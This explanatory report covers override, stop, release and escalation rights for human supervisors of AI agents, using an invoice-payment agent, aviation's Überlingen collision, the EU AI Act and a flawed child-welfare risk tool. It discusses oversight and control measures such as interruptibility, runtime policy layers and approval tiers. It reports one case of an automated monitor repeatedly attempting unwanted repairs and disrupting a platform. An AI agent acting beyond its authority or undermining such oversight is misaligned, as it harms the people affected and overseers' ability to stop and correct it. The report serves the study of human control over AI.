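# Override and escalation rights for human supervisors of deployed AI agents

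## What are override and escalation rights, and who holds them?

Override and escalation rights are an organisation's rules for who may stop, change or reverse an AI agent's actions, and which decisions must go to someone else. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software or machines. It can send an email or move money, whereas an ordinary decision tool only advises a person to do so. An override is a human act that stops, changes or reverses a decision made by the agent or by another person working with it. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Aviation and medicine had such rights long before anyone deployed an AI agent.

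Organisations usually assign two people to an agent. The operator works directly with it (AI developers often use "operator" differently, to mean the business that deploys a model). The supervisor ranks above the operator, is accountable for the operation and may intervene in it.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the parties. A firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and instructs the bank. A clerk works with the agent all day, corrects its matching and talks to suppliers on the phone. A finance supervisor is responsible for all the firm's payments, including those that three other clerks handle, and can intervene in any of them. One morning the agent prepares a payment of £18,400 to a packaging supplier whose bank details changed the week before.

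The firm gives the agent powers too. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, which is the decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. Two firms might each let an agent pay invoices up to £20,000, but at one of them a clerk checks every payment before it goes out. Both agents have the same authority, but the one whose payments are checked has much less autonomy. A supervisor who cuts the limit to £5,000 reduces the agent's authority.

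Responsibility is supposed to move with authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes both in its definition of delegation, together with accountability for the outcome. At work, however, a person can have the responsibility without the authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on interviews with workers, describes clinicians who kept the final decision and answered for it, but also finance workers who had to explain to customers a decision the system had made. A clerk in the same position as the finance workers would have to tell a supplier why the firm had not paid, without having the power to make the payment.

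### What each intervention does to the action

People use "override" loosely for several acts with quite different effects.

| Intervention | Effect on the action | The £18,400 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends it until some condition holds | The payment waits while the clerk phones the supplier |
| Stop | Ends it | The supervisor cancels the payment |
| Redirect | Changes it while the agent keeps working | The clerk tells the agent to use the old account |
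| Take over | Puts a person in the agent's place | The clerk makes the transfer by hand |
| Reverse | Undoes its effects afterwards | The firm gets the money back |
| Release | Lets a halted action go ahead | The supervisor clears the payment |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) covers most of this under "interruptibility", meaning that humans can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with their ability to do so. The list leaves out an important power, the release right, which lets its holder allow a halted action to go ahead. A stop right is the power to halt an action without anyone's permission. The firm could give every clerk the stop right and keep the release right for the supervisor. If a clerk then halts a good payment by mistake, the payment will be late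 and the supplier may be angry, but the money stays in the account.

Pausing an agent includes deciding when it will resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause using the agent's current state σ, a condition φ and an optional time limit τ. The agent halts, keeps σ, and continues from there when φ becomes true or τ runs out. If φ is "the supplier has confirmed the new account" and τ is four hours, the agent sends the payment after four hours even if nobody has phoned the supplier. Payment is then the default outcome, meaning what happens to a waiting action when nobody answers in time.

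*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the task. It also asks whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish the current step. If the invoice agent aborts after instructing the bank but before marking the invoice as paid, the invoice stays open, and the clerk who takes over may well pay it a second time.

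Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, adds that an intervention is temporary. For example, a driver pauses automatic parking until some small children have passed, or a buyer changes the quantity or timing of a single order that an AI component has decided on. In his taxonomy, raising a threshold for one case is also an intervention, but a lasting change to the system is reconfiguration. Herrmann thinks that users who have to intervene repeatedly need a reconfigured or different system. Different people can hold the power to intervene and the power to reconfigure. The clerk might correct one account number, while only the supervisor may tell the agent to hold every payment to a changed account from now on.

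Reversal is the least dependable item in the table. Bengio and colleagues report a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. That should work for entries in the firm's own ledger, but it helps much less with money in a stranger's account. Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades, deleted databases and external emails as irreversible, and want stricter limits on such tasks than on drafting an email. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), escalation after an irreversible action can support the response to the incident but cannot replace a checkpoint beforehand.

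### Overriding the agent and overruling the operator

The clerk overrides the agent when she rejects its payment. If the supervisor then pays the invoice anyway, he overrules the clerk and sides with the agent. If the clerk approves the payment and the supervisor stops it, he overrules the clerk and overrides the agent. If he cancels the payment before the clerk has seen it, he overrides only the agent.

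An organisation could log all three acts as "supervisor override", although they are quite different. When the supervisor reinstates a payment that the clerk refused, he removes a human objection, which may have rested on a reason that never reached the agent's data, whereas when he stops a payment that the clerk approved, he adds an objection. People disagree about who should prevail in such conflicts, but an organisation that does not record whose decision was overridden cannot find out how often they occur.

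### Before, during or after the action

The moment at which a person meets the agent's action limits what that person can still prevent.

When an action needs approval in advance, the agent stops and waits for an answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found at least one such mechanism in 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins. People may be asked to approve a single action, a change to a file, or a whole plan. Some systems offer only yes or no, while others let the person edit the action before approving it, so the clerk could correct the account number and then send the payment. A supervisor who approves each payment can prevent the entire loss if he can see that something is wrong. If he approves only a plan, such as "pay this week's invoices", he can stop a bad plan but not a bad payment made under a good one.

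Requiring approval causes delay and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes three tiers. Low-risk reading of data goes ahead with a log, medium-risk operations pass an automatic check on the server, and high-consequence actions, which explicitly include payments, go back to the owner for fresh approval. These tiers don't help much with the invoice agent, because nearly everything it does is a payment. The firm would have to decide which payments need approval. The four triggers in Singapore's governance framework, as Bengio and colleagues report them, are more useful for this: high stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. A payment to an unfamiliar bank account could reasonably count as an outlier.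 According to *Authorization Architectures*, how many prompts are too many is an unresolved research question.

Under monitoring, the agent proceeds unless somebody steps in. The supervisor can prevent only what the agent has not yet done when he notices a problem. If the agent queues payments during the day and sends them at six in the evening, he has until then to stop them. If it instructs the bank as soon as an invoice matches, he can only review payments after the fact. His attention is also limited. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can handle, and ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to vary by domain and goal.

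A supervisor who reviews a decision afterwards can still correct records, try to recover the money and change the rule before the next invoice arrives. That may be all the firm needs for small or reversible errors, but it probably comes too late for the £18,400.

Most organisations will want a mixture of software controls and human override. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for robots and similar agents, in which a separate layer of software checks each action against policy before it runs, monitors it while it runs, and provides for rollback and human override. Across 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, the layer intercepted about 96% of unauthorised actions and cut unsafe continuation from 100% to about 22% when conditions drifted during a task. These figures measure the software and are weak evidence of how well a supervisor in a finance office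 would do.

### Layers of oversight

Some of the people with power over an agent never see individual payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its map of who holds that power, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

The map has two main layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any humans who do the job with it, and the rules and structures around them. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer and intervene in it, along with their tools, duties and organisation. The agent and the clerk both belong to the task layer, so the supervisor oversees both and has to judge how they work together.

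Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three levels. At the real-time level, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, such as by holding the £18,400. At the systemic level, people review many cases over days or weeks and retrain the system, redesign it or alter the work around it. They might notice that the agent has accepted eleven changed bank accounts this quarter without a query, and switch that function off. At the compliance level, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when an auditor demands proof that two people approved every large payment. People at each level repeat the same steps of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They can intervene by alerting another level, so escalation often goes sideways, to a developer or a safety officer, as well as up to a boss.

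Their radiology example shows how the roles overlap. An AI tool reads head scans, marks suspected bleeding and gives a probability. A radiologist uses those marks to reach a diagnosis, which makes her a user in the task layer. When she spots a false mark and changes the tool's report, she acts as a real-time overseer. If she reports a run of similar errors, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern, a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

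Gaube and colleagues state that these are roles and that one person can fill several. This overlap can make oversight harder, because the radiologist has to catch the tool's errors in the same cases where its marks may have guided her eye. The framework lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, among the risks at this level. The clerk has the same problem whenever she both relies on the agent's matching and checks it.

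The levels also do not correspond to ranks. In the framework's air traffic control example, controllers and their supervisors both work at the real-time level and may both override the AI's recommendations. The framework lists unclear responsibility between them as one way oversight can fail. In a hiring example, filling in the framework's template revealed a similar danger: each of two designated overseers might leave the problem to the other. These examples, worked through only on paper, show that the template can reveal confusion about who is responsible, but it remains an open question whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

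### A right on paper and a usable power

To stop a payment, the invoice supervisor needs permission, skill, time, willingness and a working means of intervention, and any one of these can fail even when the other four are in place. The procedures manual may give him the right to stop payments, but he may have no login for the payment queue. He may have the login but not know that cancelling a payment leaves the invoice open for the next run. The alert may reach him too late for him to act. He may see the problem in time but hesitate because the last person who delayed a supplier's payment was blamed for a missed delivery. Or he may press the stop button, but it can't recall an instruction the bank already has.

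Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define this more strictly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions. They call apparent powers that make no real difference "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues build on this and distinguish the person's capability from the feasibility of intervening at that moment. Feasibility covers the effort, the consequences of delay and the harm that a wrong intervention could do. For example, a supervisor who can stop the agent only by halting every supplier's payment will seldom do so.

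Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions are also jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits that view. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a choice. This finding is about how people perceive their part in a failure, and it does not show that better options would have helped them prevent more crashes.

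Law can supply some of the conditions for human override. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues quote, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act therefore covers the means to intervene, but supervisors' skill, time and willingness to do so depend largely on the organisation that deploys the system, as does the choice of who can use the stop button.

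These rights are often barely documented. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public artifacts describing AI agents. Only 17 clearly stated the limits of the agent's authority. Seven clearly described escalation, and another 43 described it in part. According to the review, an artifact might require the user's approval but still leave the user with a summary that omits the affected accounts.

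## Who should have the last word, the operator or the supervisor?

If the clerk wants to hold the £18,400 payment and the supervisor wants to send it, one of them has to prevail. The supervisor is senior, but there are good arguments for letting the clerk decide, because the clerk knows the supplier, and for letting either of them stop a payment while only the supervisor may release it. In a few emergencies a machine should probably overrule them both. The choice depends a good deal on who can act in time and on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a missed error.

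### The supervisor, who answers for the result

The supervisor has to explain the month's losses to the finance director, which would be unfair if a clerk could commit the money over his objection. He also sees more than the clerk does. Suppose four suppliers, each handled by a different clerk, change their bank details in the same week, and all four new accounts are at the same small bank. Each request looks ordinary to the clerk handling it, but the supervisor sees all four, and together they look a lot like fraud.

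Supervisors have a similar view in the air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues. They monitor the AI tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors of airspace, merging sectors when the load is too low and splitting them when it is too high. A controller who is busy keeping aircraft apart in one sector can't also do this.

The case for giving the supervisor the last word is even stronger when nobody can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues want "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks than for reversible ones. An authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience or perceived competence between two parties. On that view, a senior person should decide on a transfer to a new account but need not review a draft email. They also warn that a steep gradient can keep junior people from voicing concerns.

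Supervisors can exercise the last word only on work they have time to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a software practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Another practitioner described a backlog because agents produced code faster than people could review it. Supervisors in this position take the blame for every case although they decide only a small share of them. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column syndicated in The Straits Times, uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails.

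Accountability is a reason to give the supervisor power over the payments he answers for, and equally a reason not to hold him responsible for payments he had no chance to see.

### The operator, who is closest to the case

The clerk has phoned the supplier and may have noticed that the person who answered couldn't name the last order. This is situational knowledge, meaning knowledge of the case at hand that is in neither the agent's data nor on the supervisor's screen. The clerk is also at her desk when the agent acts, while the supervisor may be in a meeting.

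Automated insulin delivery is probably the clearest case for giving the operator the last word. In the version Gaube and colleagues describe, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the patient's background insulin, often while the patient sleeps. Clinicians prescribe and configure the system, but the patient may override its dosing suggestions or suspend the automation at any time. Sensors can lose their signal or give false readings, and a patient can feel the shaking and sweating of low blood sugar even when the display looks normal. The patient also bears the consequences, and no clinician could approve every dose through the night.

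The clerk has a weaker claim to the last word than the patient does, because the money isn't hers and a fraudster who wants to change a bank account will try to convince her first. Being close to a case helps frontline staff catch some of a system's errors, as call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did with miscalculated child-welfare risk scores, but it doesn't help with everything that can go wrong.

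In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, a woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it, but no change went live until she had tried it in a private test version and approved it. She was the operator and had no supervisor above her, so she alone had the right to approve releases. She could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and several of the monitors she relied on for this checked only that some intermediate step had happened. The study draws on two interviews and six months of project records, and Ferris and Bonilla say it does not establish that the arrangement led to fewer defects.

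### Anyone may stop, only the supervisor may release

Letting both the clerk and the supervisor stop a payment, but only the supervisor release it, uses what each of them knows. The clerk can act on the odd phone call at once, and the supervisor can then compare the payment with the others before any money leaves. This arrangement assumes that a mistaken halt does less damage than a mistaken payment.

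Industry has long used this division, under the name stop-work authority. The US regulator of offshore oil and gas adopted a version in 2013. Every worker on a facility has the authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work that creates an imminent risk or danger, and anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. The rule can't make a junior worker willing to halt a job that the boss has ordered, but it does establish who can stop work and who can restart it, and the worker doesn't have to persuade anyone first.

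Toyota's assembly lines have a milder version. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving for the moment, but it stops when the car reaches the end of that work station unless the team leader has cleared the problem. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little, even if workers are often wrong.

#### A worked example

Who should have the last word depends more than one might expect on how much a mistake costs. In an invented example, an agent prepares 1,000 payment batches, ten of which are bad. Each bad batch costs $20,000 if paid, so the company would lose $200,000 without oversight. The operator stops 60% of the bad batches and mistakenly stops 5% of the good ones. The supervisor has better judgment and recognises 80% of the bad batches, but he reaches only half of those in time, so he stops 40%. He also mistakenly stops 1% of the good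 ones.

Each wrong stop costs $200 for the delay and the work of sorting it out, and the company bears that cost even when the supervisor later releases the batch. The expected loss is then

loss = $20,000 × (bad batches paid) + $200 × (good batches stopped).

If only the supervisor may stop batches, six bad batches go out and he holds up 9.9 good ones on average. If only the operator may stop them, four bad batches go out, but she holds up 49.5 good ones.

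If either person may stop a batch but only the supervisor may release it, 3.6 bad batches get through. The operator stops six bad batches, and the supervisor wrongly releases 20% of them, or 1.2. The operator misses the other four, and the supervisor stops 40% of those, letting 2.4 through. A good batch goes unstopped only if both people leave it alone, which happens 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of the time. The other 5.95%, about 58.9 of the 990 good batches, are stopped.

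| Arrangement | Bad batches paid | Good batches stopped | Loss if a wrong stop costs $200 | Loss if a wrong stop costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor stops | 6 | 9.9 | $121,980 | $139,800 |
| Only the operator stops | 4 | 49.5 | $89,900 | $179,000 |
| Either stops, the supervisor releases | 3.6 | 58.9 | $83,781 | $189,810 |

If a wrong stop costs $200, the split arrangement is the cheapest and the supervisor alone is the most expensive. At $2,000, which might be realistic if a late batch halts a factory, the order reverses, and the split saves only about $10,000 compared with having nobody watch. The split is cheapest below about $850 per wrong stop, the operator alone between about $850 and $1,010, and the supervisor alone above that. Reducing the cost of wrong stops, as Toyota does, makes the split more favourable.

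These figures assume that the two people's errors are independent, so the supervisor is as likely to catch a bad batch that the operator missed as any other bad batch, and his mistakes about good batches are unrelated to hers. That is optimistic, because if both read the same summary from the same agent, a forged invoice that fools her will often fool him too. At $200 per wrong stop, the split beats the operator alone only if the supervisor catches at least about 32% of the bad batches she missed, compared with 40% in the example. It also loses its advantage if he wrongly releases more than about a quarter of the bad batches she stopped. The split's advantage in this example is therefore small, and a supervisor who tends to side with the agent would eliminate it.

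#### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

A stricter arrangement requires senior people to approve every action before it goes ahead. Amazon reportedly chose this in March 2026, after a series of outages on its retail site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code.

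Other accounts describe something less specific. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports on internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. That requirement depends on the system at risk, not on the engineer's seniority or use of AI, so it could be true even if Amazon's denial is accurate. Whether the sign-off rule ever existed is still in dispute.

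Universal sign-off is still worth testing as a design. In the payment example, the supervisor would see every batch before it goes out. He would stop eight of the ten bad ones, and the loss from errors would fall to $41,980. But all 1,000 batches would have to wait for him. At $200 per wrong stop, sign-off is cheaper than the split only if waiting costs less than about $42 a batch. He would also have to recognise 80% of the bad batches while reading a thousand in a row, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Amazon has also been cutting the staff who might do this reading. Roytburg reports that the company laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January.

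Sign-off by a senior engineer might not have prevented the one incident in which Amazon admits that an AI tool played a part. By the company's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The senior engineer would have caught the error only by knowing that the wiki was outdated or by checking the advice against another source. Amazon also says that its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have, a problem that sign-off does not address.

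### When nothing can wait

All of these arrangements work only if the action can safely wait. A payment, for example, can wait, though the delay annoys the supplier. Aircraft cannot be parked or paused, as Gaube and colleagues point out. A right only to stop the AI is therefore of little use to an air traffic controller, who must immediately give the pilot another route if she rejects the AI's suggestion.

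In the template, controllers and supervisors may both override the AI's recommendations immediately and disable a malfunctioning tool. Dividing their responsibilities should prevent most conflicts. Controllers make the immediate decisions in their own sectors, planning controllers coordinate handovers and traffic flow, and supervisors decide whether a system is on or off. But a controller might switch off a tool that gives her bad routes while the supervisor wants it running because the next sector is overloaded. The template has no rule for whose decision stands, so neither has the last word.

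A disagreement between two overseers is less dangerous if the person at the controls hears from only one of them. On 1 July 2002, a flight crew heard from two sources at once.

#### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, known as TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The two TCAS units exchange signals directly, without going through the controller, and coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

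The controller didn't know this and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The crews collided because they ranked TCAS and the controller differently. Giving priority to either one would probably have saved them if both crews had done the same. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed about a thousand feet below it. Germany's air accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manufacturer's and airlines' instructions, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important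 protection and TCAS as an additional one.

There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, outranks the air traffic controller. A pilot who receives a TCAS order to climb or descend must follow it even if the controller has ordered something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of such an order must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from the others, so the person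 who loses the last word is also no longer accountable for the result.

#### What an AI agent would need to earn the same power

TCAS has the last word only on whether to go up or down, and for less than a minute. It measures the danger itself instead of relying on a controller's radar picture, and it acts when a conversation between pilot and controller would take too long. Its task is also very narrow, and it had years of service behind it. A general-purpose agent that pays invoices has few of these advantages, so Überlingen doesn't show that the agent should be able to overrule the clerk.

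Ferris and Bonilla describe what can happen when a machine gets this sort of power too easily. A monitor on the healthcare platform mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure. It also had permission to repair failures, so it repeatedly attempted a repair and disrupted the platform. Such incidents lead them to ask, among other things, whether a check measures the outcome people want or a convenient stand-in, and whether its authority is narrow enough that a wrong verdict can't immediately cause harm.

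For payments, a machine should probably have only the power to stop a transfer. A separate program, which the agent cannot alter, could block any transfer above a fixed sum to an account less than a day old, even if the clerk and the supervisor have both approved it. A mistaken block would delay the payment, but a program that could send the money over both their objections could lose all of it, and a finance office hardly ever has an emergency that requires such a program.

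### What the EU AI Act settles

The AI Act regulates oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job applicants or people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not one of them. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

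Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output, or decide not to use the system, "in any particular situation". The stop button, or a similar procedure, must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent is open to argument. The article doesn't specify who may restart a system after it has been stopped.

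Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block the action by declining to confirm the match. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two, in which case a supervisor who sees a match can't overrule an operator who doesn't.

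The word "separately" matters for the same reason as independence in the payment example. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match only one time in a hundred. If the second person can see the first one's answer, the pair may do little better than one person. The rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. This is a large exception, because agencies in these areas are among the most likely users.

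Article 26 turns to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty to suspend falls on the organisation as a whole, which has to work out for itself whether a clerk may give the order. (Affected people have separate rights, including in some cases a right to an explanation.)

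Neither article contains a general ranking of the operator and the supervisor. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses, so its use of the word doesn't imply a ranking either. The deployer assigns oversight to "natural persons", who could be the clerk, the supervisor or both. Article 26 also expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

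Article 14 is about what the provider must build. The more natural reading is that it protects a clerk's power to override the system and leaves her relations with her supervisor to the company, so a deployer could give either of them the final decision and comply equally well on this point. A clerk with an assigned oversight role might object that she can't really override the output "in any particular situation" if her supervisor reinstates it every time. She has a point, particularly if he does so without looking.

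## What does a supervisor need to know before overriding?

A supervisor about to overrule a clerk on a payment needs to know what the clerk knows about it, and the supervisor's screen probably doesn't show that. The clerk can't see the other payments the supervisor is responsible for. The agent has its own log, which perhaps neither of them has read.

### What each party sees

| Party | Sees | Is likely to miss |
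|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The invoice, the supplier on the phone, local exceptions such as an order split into two deliveries | The same supplier's invoices at other sites, a policy change that hasn't reached her |
| Supervisor | Patterns across clerks and sites, company policy, earlier frauds | What the supplier said on the phone, and why this case is unusual |
| Agent | The invoice, the purchase order, its log of the steps it took | Anything that nobody entered into the system |

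Whether an override is right can therefore depend on whose evidence we use. In the case of the £18,400 payment, the supervisor has noticed several suppliers moving to accounts at the same bank, and he puts the chance of fraud at 20%. If a wrong stop costs the firm £200, paying has an expected loss of 0.2 × £18,400 = £3,680 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.8 × £200 = £160, so he should stop the payment.

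The clerk, however, has rung the supplier on a number she has used for years, and her usual contact confirmed the new account. If such a confirmation is 50 times as likely when the change is genuine as when it is fraudulent, the odds of fraud fall from 1:4 to 1:200, a probability of about 0.5%. The expected loss is now about £92 from paying and about £199 from stopping the payment. Stopping it was sensible given what the supervisor knew, but adding the clerk's information makes it a mistake.

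The value of the call depends largely on which number she rang. If she used the one printed on the new invoice, she may have spoken to the fraudster, and the call proves almost nothing. A note reading "supplier confirmed by phone" doesn't show which number she used.

It is hard to measure how much situational knowledge adds in real cases. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for college advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk. One student, for instance, had a medical condition, absent from the algorithm's data, that ruled out walking long distances, so the adviser put together a timetable with classrooms close to each other.

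Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's later result, if the adviser took it because of relevant context that the algorithm lacks, and if it helps students in that situation more than it helps others. If advisers target their actions this way, the actions should predict results even among students whose data look the same to the algorithm. The researchers therefore paired students with nearly identical records, randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs, and checked whether the real actions predicted grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones.

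Five of the 20 types of action passed the test for at least one result. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, or 67%. That share doesn't measure how often advisers used private knowledge, because it counts every action of those five types, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on X, A and Y alone can't establish expert targeting. Three of the five types were associated with worse results. Advisers may have spotted students in trouble, or the advice may have been bad. The advisers' notes make the first explanation more plausible, since they mention money problems, personal circumstances and career goals.

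People can also claim to have context when they have little. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they pointed to the algorithm's emphasis on historical data and its lack of contextual knowledge, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score. They may often have been right, but a caseworker can say that the algorithm lacks context whether or not she knows anything useful about the family. A supervisor who hears this should ask the caseworker what she knows.

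### How information fails to reach the supervisor

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues. They say the relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly.

A supervisor may lack information because it is scattered across systems, late or hidden. The clerk might record her doubts about the phone call in the supplier's contact file, which doesn't appear on the supervisor's payment screen. Her note might reach his screen at seven, an hour after the agent has sent the day's payments. Or she may not write the note at all, because she would rather not give her boss bad news.

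Even if the note appears in time, the supervisor may overlook it. It could be the ninth line on a page where the amount is in bold and a green tick shows that the invoice matches the order. Gaube and colleagues blame such misses on poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training. A supervisor who watches many agents has less time for each note.

The supervisor may also read the note and draw the wrong conclusion. "Contact couldn't name last order" might describe a fraudster or a temp covering the phones. The clerk knows that this supplier has only two employees and has never used temps, but the supervisor doesn't, so he assumes the contact was a temp and releases the payment. People's prior beliefs and how bad they think a mistake would be both affect such judgments. Gaube and colleagues suggest setting clear standards for what counts as a problem and giving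 feedback on how earlier cases turned out.

These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. Giving the supervisor access to every system lets him see the clerk's note, but he may overlook it because he also has many more pages to read.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline let researchers see how people respond when a machine gives them wrong information that they can check against other sources. Call workers there decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation, or "screen in" the report. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20.

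Two models estimated each child's probability of being removed from the home and of being reported to the hotline again. The worker saw the highest score that any child in the case received from either model. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had been using wrong inputs. Database queries had returned zeros in place of real values, including for some families' past contact with child services. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were much too low and others too high.

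*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. The fault created a comparison that researchers could not ethically have arranged, because they would have had to deliberately show wrong scores to people handling real reports of child abuse. The study compared workers' decisions with the displayed scores and with recalculated ones. Its sample contained 11,802 referrals, each a call about one or more children, from the 19 months before the tool's introduction and the 17 months after it. It excluded calls without a score and calls on which workers had no decision to make because the law required an investigation or one was already open.

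Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but their choices afterwards matched the risk scores more closely. Among cases whose recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, they screened in 71%, up from 58%.

The workers did not follow the tool blindly, though. They screened in 66% of all cases that it displayed as mandatory, but 57% of those it had wrongly flagged. Scores that were too low misled them even less. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. When a case should have been labeled mandatory based on its recalculated score, workers screened it in at roughly the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

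De-Arteaga and colleagues think that independent access to the records was a key reason. Workers had the information from the call and could open the county's data system, which still showed a family's correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. Workers hired later would not have had that practice and might have relied on the score more.

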